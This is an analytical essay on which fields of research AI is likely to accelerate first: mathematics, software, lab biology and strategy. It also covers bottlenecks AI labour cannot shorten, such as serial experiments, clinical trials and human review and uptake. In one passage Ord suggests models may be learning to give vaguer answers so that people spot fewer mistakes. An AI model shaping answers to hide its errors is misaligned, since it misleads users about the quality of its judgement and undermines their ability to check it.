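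Even so, the cases show that a large fall in the cost of a task does not by itself mean that people who paid the old price wasted their money. The price of a genome fell much further between 2000 and 2015 than the price of computing power did between 1998 and 2001, yet the early genome was worth having because it was useful for the later ones.

These cases are less informative about philosophy or strategy. Ferguson could point to the first wrong digit in Shanks's value, and researchers can compare a predicted protein with a measured one. Nobody can check an argument about ethics that way, so it would be much harder to tell whether later work had overtaken it. The history of AI comes closest to a conceptual case, because the early programs embodied theories about how people see, speak and play chess. Sutton and Brooks both considered this history and disagreed about how much of the human contribution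 had survived.

In these cases, data, methods and well-posed problems mostly lasted better than individual results. Kovalevskiy and colleagues recount that the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had asserted that each sequence of amino acids takes on a specific shape, which raised the question of whether anyone could predict the shape from the sequence alone. Decades later, people building AI systems such as AlphaFold could work on that question without having to come up with it themselves.

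Methods have a more mixed record. Machin's formula and Metcalfe's search became more useful as computers improved, but learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision. Data lasted when other people could access and use it. The genome researchers had agreed at meetings in Bermuda to release their sequences quickly, and the Protein Data Bank kept its structures open to everyone in a consistent form.

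The amount of drudgery did not affect whether earlier work stayed useful. The protein structures took far more of it than Shanks's digits of pi, but they stayed useful because DeepMind could train a system on them. Anyone who wants more digits of pi has a computer start again from the beginning.

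## Which kinds of research will AI speed up first, and how soon?

AI is speeding up some kinds of research much earlier than others, so anyone who wants to defer a question needs a forecast for that kind of research, rather than a single date for "advanced AI."

### What makes research easy to speed up

Early AI help is more likely in fields with cheap automatic checking, plentiful data, short feedback loops, little physical work and strong commercial demand.

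The ability to check results is probably the most important factor, because it helps in both training and using an AI system. A developer can let the system attempt a problem thousands of times and reward whatever passes the check. A user can then run many attempts and keep one that passes. Software tests and computer-checked proofs make both possible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a program able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress in the same way. They could not establish whether today's AI reviewers are that good.

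Even in mathematics, some claims are much easier to check than others. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the same data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Similarly, if an AI proposes a delivery plan, its users can easily calculate the plan's cost but may struggle to confirm that it is the best one.

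Data matter because AI systems learn from examples, as AlphaFold2 did from the Protein Data Bank. The speed of feedback limits how many attempts researchers can make in a month. A faulty program may fail within seconds, while a biologist can wait days to learn that a culture has died. Physical work needs equipment and skilled people as well as advice.

Commercial demand affects which uses companies develop first, though it may matter least of the five factors. The start-up Physical Superintelligence hopes to turn breakthroughs in theoretical physics into technology, but for now it earns its revenue by helping data centres run more efficiently, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Yet AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, even though few customers pay for theorems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*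 (2026) suggests one reason is that research-level proofs make OpenAI's models look close to general intelligence, which could help the company's planned stock market launch.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, though the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

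Someone already knew the answer to each of those problems when Epoch set them. AI systems have done much worse on unsolved problems. In a fixed-budget run on Epoch's set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two.

OpenAI has published far more results on open problems. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced most of the work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium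 service. If 372 of 4,000 problems yielded a result, the success rate was about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it thought minor, or lower, because some of the published results may be wrong.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, so at least 2.4% of the release had faults. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, so the review of most manuscripts had hardly begun. Andrew Sutherland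 of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of them to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

A result formalised in Lean can also be open to doubt. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code contained a solution, but a different one from the paper's. In that case, the code would show that the problem was solved without confirming the paper's solution. Two mathematicians who had been working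 on the problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied. If the allegation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do by itself.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that it had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, disproved a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can be, and proved that the Yang–Mills theory used in physics is mathematically sound. It released the first two results but gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof only to a committee of five physicists, so nobody else could check it. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that both companies supplied Lean proofs and that Anthropic's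 passed three independently written checkers. It found no public record of a full check by human mathematicians.

How much these results speed up mathematics depends on what people need from an answer. Scott Aaronson, who helped formulate a conjecture about quantum computing, accepts a proof that a user of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 obtained, although he does not fully understand it. People can already use that proof if they only need to know whether the conjecture holds, but they need an explanation to learn a method from it, and the explanations vary in quality. One mathematician found an OpenAI paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Another noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than usual.

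AI has begun to help with many precisely stated mathematical questions. A researcher who set one aside in 2025 may already be able to get an answer with a few hours of computing, although success rates on open problems suggest that most attempts still fail.

### Software and machine learning

METR measures AI's progress in software by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

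METR can no longer measure the best systems well. To find a system's time horizon, it needs tasks long enough that the system fails about half of them, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. The speed of progress is also uncertain. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates by several groups put the doubling time closer to four months.

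If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a month of full-time work in the spring of 2027 and a year of work in the summer of 2028. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so the dates could be earlier. They apply mainly to tasks with clear success criteria, and even on those the system would fail half the time. Doubling the horizon also would not necessarily double the speed of research.

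Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in its research more directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models did the rating.

Even if the ratings are accurate, they may imply only a modest AI uplift. If supervision takes no time and the other 74% of the work needs as much human effort as before, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. A hundredfold increase would require AI to lead 99% of the work. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives with work it does not lead, so the real uplift could be larger.

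Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the AI could not look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a certain kind of model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The team gave each question to an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

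The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they scored the two finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had abandoned their ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then argued that no such approach could work. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, raising many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

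These were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclosed as a possible bias. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up a less likely explanation. But they could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers have since released newer models.

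Agents have done much better on machine learning tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently. This difference is consistent with agents doing better where results are easy to check. An agent can see from the score at once whether it has made training faster, but it has no score for whether it has chosen a dull question or dropped a good hypothesis. A team could therefore reasonably wait until next year to code an experiment, but it has less reason to expect that AI will be good at choosing which experiment to run by then.

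### Laboratory biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help with physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

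So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggested some benefit. The group with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is also consistent with no benefit.

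The participants' records show that the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. This may partly explain why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The team suggested that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination.

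The trial measured how well beginners learned known procedures, not how fast biologists make discoveries. Trained biologists might gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer, or less because they already know the procedures. The models were more than a year old by autumn 2026, and no comparable trial of newer ones appears to have come out. The result is weak evidence about what AI will do for biology in 2030, but it is a good reason not to infer success in the laboratory from high scores on biology tests.

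Biology research done on a computer has already sped up far more than laboratory work, as the AlphaFold database shows. A laboratory might still need months to find out what happens when it alters a protein in a living cell. Physics has a similar division. Matt Pines, the head of Physical Superintelligence, noted that physicists, unlike mathematicians, have to verify computed conclusions by experiment.

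### Strategy, philosophy and forecasting

Vaintrob and her co-authors define the early period by the growth of research capacity in AI strategy, so a measurement of AI uplift in that field would be especially useful, but none seems to exist. Researchers have not published anything like the biology trial for strategists or philosophers, and it is hard to see what such a trial should measure. It could count essays or arguments, but more of them might not mean more progress.

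Strategy and philosophy have some of the features that predict early acceleration but lack others. Neither needs physical work, and both have plenty of text for an AI to learn from. But philosophers disagree about which texts are right, and strategists may not find out for years, if ever, whether their advice was good.

Forecasting should be easier to measure, because researchers can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. An AI system can practise on questions that resolve within weeks, or on past events it has not read about, but not in the same way on questions about the world in 2045. AI could therefore become excellent at forecasting next month's events while remaining untested on the long-range questions that matter most to strategists.

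In an interview that the podcast host Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord compared asking current models about an unfamiliar topic to talking with a good university researcher over a beer. But he expected at least one blatant error an hour, and other mistakes that a non-specialist could not detect. He also thought the models might be learning to give vaguer answers to avoid mistakes people can spot. In a field without agreed answers, fewer visible mistakes would look like progress even if the models' judgement had not improved.

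The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is the closest we have to a measurement. Their agents failed to work out what evidence would settle a question and to recognise when to start again, and a strategist has to do both. The agents also had experiments that could expose a bad idea, which strategists often lack. This suggests that AI will speed up strategy later than software engineering, but two rejected papers are too little evidence to estimate how much later.

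### Using concepts and inventing them

Vaintrob and her co-authors conjecture that AI may be able to do strategic research within a fixed set of concepts before it can devise good new ones. For example, an AI might compare a thousand scenarios for a military coup and still overlook a way of seizing power that nobody would call a coup. If the conjecture is right, clearer concepts from human researchers would stay useful even after AI overtook most of their other work, because AI systems would use those concepts.

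Ord made a similar point about mathematics in his interview with Wiblin. There are infinitely many true statements, and someone has to choose the ones worth proving. Mathematicians also sometimes create a theory that lets them ask questions they could not have asked before. Until Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could state precisely how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said that AI systems had not shown any ability to create such theories, though he allowed that they might learn to.

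He did not think automated proofs would put mathematicians out of work. He said that until the 20th century they spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and later much of it on manipulating formulas. Machines took over both tasks, and mathematicians moved on to other parts of the subject. If AI takes over proofs, they may spend more time choosing questions and building theories.

Some results from autumn 2026 count against the conjecture, at least in mathematics. Many of them came from a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices, and Root.cz concludes that AI is apparently creating new general-purpose mathematical tools. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because these were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not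 reply when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

This evidence suggests the conjecture may be wrong but does not refute it. People had posed the most famous of the questions decades earlier, and a new method for answering an old question is a smaller contribution than Shannon's. Clearer evidence against the conjecture would be a concept introduced by an AI that researchers adopted because it let them ask better questions.

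AI could become good at inventing mathematical concepts years before it is any good at inventing strategic ones. An AI can try out many mathematical concepts and keep those that lead to theorems a computer can check, but nobody has a similar test for a new way of thinking about political power.

The conjecture also leaves open how long the gap would last. If AI learned to devise good concepts a few months after it mastered research within existing ones, strategists could defer nearly as much work as before. A gap of several years would give them a much stronger reason to develop concepts now.

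### When forecasters expect research to be automated

Forecasts of when AI will automate research differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events. OpenAI set a target for an automated AI researcher in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). Ord gave a date in the July interview.

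| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Vaintrob and her co-authors | A hundredfold increase in capacity for research on AI strategy, and a month or two to use it | About 2031, range 2027 to 2041 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast | 2038 (median) |
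| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |

OpenAI's target is the earliest and covers only AI research. In September 2026 the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even if OpenAI meets its target, a philosopher or a biologist might wait much longer for comparable help.

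The hundredfold increase that Vaintrob and her co-authors expect may be easier to reach than Ord's doubling. Few people work on AI strategy, so multiplying their capacity by a hundred could take much less AI labour than doubling the progress of all science and technology. The institute's definition is very hard to meet, because AI has to outperform professionals in every such occupation. AI might give a researcher excellent help with statistics while still falling short in diplomacy, for example.

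The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AI of this kind will exist before 2100. Combined with the median date, that implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent AI test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a faster trend, with METR's time horizon doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, a possibility he associated with Kokotajlo, but he thought a later date more likely. He thought much depends on whether AI can be improved through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or only through rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

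Ord also expected a delay between very intelligent AI and AI that can do senior jobs. He compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need between six months and 20 years to gain enough experience, depending on the job, because even many copies of it cannot experience events that have not happened yet. This delay would hardly affect mathematics, but it might affect advice on how to run an institution.

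Forecasters underestimated AI in one of these studies and overestimated it in another. Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators beforehand how the agents would do, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents resolved all but one of the errors they met. For the biology trial, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Moving every forecast of AI help a few years earlier would have corrected the first mistake but made the second one worse.

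## Which parts of research will AI labour not shorten?

AI could do the thinking in a project a hundred times faster and still bring the answer only a little sooner, if most of the time goes on something else. Engineers met the same problem when they began building computers with many processors. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that some steps of a program have to run one after another, so extra processors speed up only the rest. His successors turned the point into a formula known as Amdahl's law:

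speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

In a research project, p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work.

A five-year study might consist of one year of design, two years of following the participants and two years of data analysis. If AI makes the design and analysis 100 times faster but cannot shorten the follow-up, p is 0.6 and k is 100. The study then takes 0.01 + 2 + 0.02 = 2.03 years, a speed-up of about 2.5. If AI made the same work only 10 times faster, the study would take 2.3 years. Going from 10 to 100 times faster therefore saves only about three months, and no AI can bring the study below its incompressible time, the two years of follow-up.

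Végh (2017) notes in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* that Amdahl's law holds for any activity that people can partly divide up, whether or not it involves computers. He also warns that people often mistake p, which is a share of time, for a share of the instructions in a program. Researchers could make a similar mistake by measuring p in labour. If the follow-up takes 40% of the study's time but only 5% of the staff's work, someone who set p at 0.95 would expect a speed-up of about 17 instead of 2.5.

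p doesn't stay fixed either, since AI keeps taking over new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI quickly becomes more productive at the tasks it can do, but takes over the remaining human tasks so slowly that they make up a growing share of the effective cost of research and eventually limit its speed. In that scenario, a list of the tasks AI still can't do would be more useful for deciding what to defer than news that AI has become faster at the others.

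Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, listed five things in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that would still hold back an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies. They are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic for anyone to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Missing data limits particle physicists, for example, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

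Amodei thought that AI would in time find ways around many of these limits, though never around physical laws. It might replace some animal experiments with cell cultures, or help build a bigger accelerator. A commenter quoted in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* went further and doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. The delays may therefore not be permanent, but a researcher who defers a question needs the workaround by a particular date, and one found in 2045 won't help if the answer is needed in 2032.

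### Steps that wait for earlier steps

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at once. He is objecting to economic models in which enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. No number of engineers, for example, will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. Better tools let a field use more researchers at once. An accurate simulator of the factory, for instance, would let the engineers test many changes in parallel.

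Ord wanted to begin early on research with long chains of stages, each depending on the one before. More workers cannot shorten such a chain, but faster workers can if the stages consist of thinking. Amodei assumed an AI that works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which would finish a 25-year chain of pure thought in three months to two and a half years.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Ten three-month training runs, each depending on the results of the one before, would take two and a half years even if AI planned each run in minutes. Developers can avoid some of this wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either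 method can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow AI research.

Coordinating large numbers of workers also takes time. In Végh's comparison, an early supercomputer called the Intel Delta ran a standard test at 3% efficiency, so its 512 processors did the work of about 15. A Fujitsu machine from the same period, also with 512 processors, did the work of nearly 150, so organisation can evidently make a tenfold difference. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experiment logs directly. To measure the limit, he would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and see when extra agents stop helping. He says hardly anyone has studied this question.

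It is less clear whether ideas need time to mature. *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a toy model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can work on 900 of those at the same time, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four chains of 25 years each. Four people could finish these chains in 25 years, but adding more people would not make it faster.

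The post suggests that a chain might take so long because, in the worst case, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see the problem in a new way. It cites the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics as examples. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two more from Nate Soares, an alignment researcher: Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

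These histories could be explained by ideas developing slowly, by researchers being replaced slowly, or by both. AI could remove much of the second delay, because a new copy of a system starts with everything the old one knew, without years of education. But it might not bring the new perspectives that a new generation does. Trammell observes that copies of today's models share the same biases, and he guesses that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied.

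Amodei thought that more or better thinking could have brought many discoveries forward. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. This example supports him only in part, since biologists may have needed other findings before the idea made sense. The speed of AI in mathematics is better evidence. OpenAI's model, for example, needed only a few days for its Navier–Stokes solution. So far there is little sign that reasoning has to take a long time, except when people do it or it has to wait for experiments. The need for a long series of experiments is therefore a stronger reason to start research early than the need for a long chain of reasoning.

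A commenter under the LessWrong post objected that its examples all came from theory, and that engineering can use far more people at once, as it does in wartime. The reply was that this is true once someone has worked out how to approach the problem, and that alignment had not reached that point. Both could be right, since a field may need a few people for a long time and then many for a short time. AI labour that arrives late would help most with the second stage.

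### Waiting for people's bodies

AI labour will not shorten the years a study must follow people to see who becomes ill. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948, enrolling about 5,200 residents of a Massachusetts town and following them to see who would develop heart disease. Its 1961 report on risk factors drew on six years of follow-up. No analysis in 1949 could have shown which participants would have a heart attack in 1955. A team that begins a similar study in 2031 instead of 2026 will have its ten-year results in 2041 instead of 2036.

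Drug trials are shorter, but they run one after another. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites data from 2011 to 2020 on drugs that went from the first human trial to approval. Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years, and the larger phase III trials took 3.3. The regulatory process added 1.3 years, for a total of 10.5. The length of a single study depends heavily on the disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* reports average study lengths from 1.1 years for drugs for the sense organs to 3.9 years for drugs against cancer and immune disorders.

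Clinical development times have not fallen as AI has improved. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to figures in Applied Clinical Trials (2026) from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes the long timelines to slow enrolment, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. The median time to enrol participants rose to more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026).

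AI could shorten some of this by searching medical records for suitable patients, preparing the next trial while the current one is running, and drafting the application to the ethics committee, although the committee's members would still have to read it. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the three phases needs 16 months for enrolment, and AI eliminates the time that both enrolment and the regulatory process take. That would remove 5.3 of the 10.5 years, making development about twice as fast. Closing the gaps between trials would save additional time. A hundredfold speed-up would also require shorter treatment and follow-up.

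AI may do more good by improving the drugs that enter trials. IQVIA (2026) compared drug programmes that used AI with others at similar small companies. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, which IQVIA called a tantalising benefit, even as development times across the industry grew. Phase I success is weak evidence that a drug will cure patients. But if the advantage lasts into the later phases, researchers would get more working drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would take just as long to develop.

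### Ways to shorten a trial

Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the harm. The number of participants needed falls with the square of the effect. If AI found a drug that worked twice as well, its trial would need a quarter as many participants, and enrolling them at the same rate would take four months instead of 16. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thought that two might have been enough. The vaccines had a large effect on a disease that was spreading fast, so researchers could quickly count who fell ill. A large effect would shorten a trial much less if the drug were meant to prevent dementia thirty years later.

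For slow diseases, researchers can measure a surrogate outcome, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that they expect to predict the result patients care about. In the United States, a drug can receive accelerated approval based on such a sign. The evidence on how much time this saves is mixed. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates a saving of about three years. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* looked at drugs for rare diseases approved between 2020 and 2023. Among drugs that the regulator had already expedited in other ways, the median time was 7.2 years both for the 19 with accelerated approval and for the 28 without it. One cancer drug, adagrasib, took only 2.9 years. The equal medians don't prove that surrogates save no time, since the groups were small and accelerated approval may have gone to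 drugs for harder diseases, but they do make it unsafe to count on saving three years.

Surrogates also depend on earlier long studies. To find out whether a blood test predicts dementia, researchers have to take blood from healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill. Amodei's best guess was that a drug against ageing would most need reliable markers of ageing, because ageing itself takes decades to observe. AI could search old records for such markers, but only if somebody kept the records and the samples. A long study that starts now could provide markers that shorten many later studies.

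Another way to save time is to run trials in parallel. Testing ten drugs at once gives ten answers in the time of one, and Amodei expected a great deal of this, but each answer still takes as long as before. Overlapping the phases of one drug's development would shorten it, by as much as 3.3 years if phase II and phase III ran at the same time. But the developer would have to choose the dose for the larger phase III trial before seeing the phase II results, and might expose thousands of people to a drug that phase II would have ruled out.

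Simulation could in principle remove the wait, as AlphaFold's predictions already do for many protein structures. In AI research, developers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues caution that developers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale. Amodei hoped that simulations might one day predict what a drug does in people well enough to reduce the number of trials. Researchers would have to test any such simulation against real patients before relying on it.

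### Reading, trusting and using a result

A finished result helps nobody until people understand it, trust it and act on it. This process, called uptake, depends on human attention. A software company has provided unusually good measurements of how that attention changes when AI increases output.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their individual output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. In the tenth month, output per developer had nearly doubled. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

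The company kept up mostly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment falling from about 39% to 21%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance.

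Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, and they were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied one company that did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them.

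Human review slowed the company only while the company required it. People can speed up uptake by checking less, but they cannot speed up a patient's recovery that way. The risk of checking less depends on how serious a mistake would be. A software company can quickly withdraw a faulty change, but a health service cannot take back a treatment it has already given to a million people.

Kostakos (2026) writes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers, and he wants human reviewers to stop judging the prose, since good prose is no longer evidence of hard work. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise thought that AI would produce ideas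 easily, but that telling the good ones from the bad would be difficult.

AI reviewers may relieve some of the pressure. In 2026 two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, let authors try a reviewing tool from Google. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and that 35.4% of theory authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is stronger evidence that the tool is useful, because it depends on finding real gaps, whereas authors can be pleased with bad advice. Neither figure measures how many errors the tool missed, which readers would need to know before trusting a paper that only AI had checked.

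Political procedures are slower than publishing, and many are slow by law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites time lags as a reason to start some work years before a problem arrives. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Politicians serve fixed terms, and replacing a chief executive can take months or years. People also need time to learn. If they still make the major decisions once superintelligence exists, their choices will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not be able to catch up during rapid change.

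MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of the past century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They write that, for the people involved, this would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI could help, for example by shortening the search for agreements that rival governments would both accept, but legislatures would still have to debate and ratify them.

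Some results also have to reach people physically. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time.

### Starting the slow part first

Suppose the researchers planning the five-year study expect AI to become a large help in five years, as Vaintrob and her co-authors guess it will for AI strategy. They could do all the work now, defer all of it, or collect the data now and analyse it later.

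| Plan | Answer arrives | Work done without the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything now | Year 5.00 | Design, follow-up and analysis |
| Defer everything | Year 7.03 | None |
| Collect the data now, defer the analysis | Year 5.02 | Design and follow-up |

If the researchers collect the data now and leave the analysis to AI, they get the answer about a week later than if they had done everything by hand, but they save two years of analysis. If they defer the data collection too, they wait two years longer. Collecting the data now also limits the damage if the AI help comes late, because they can still analyse the data themselves.

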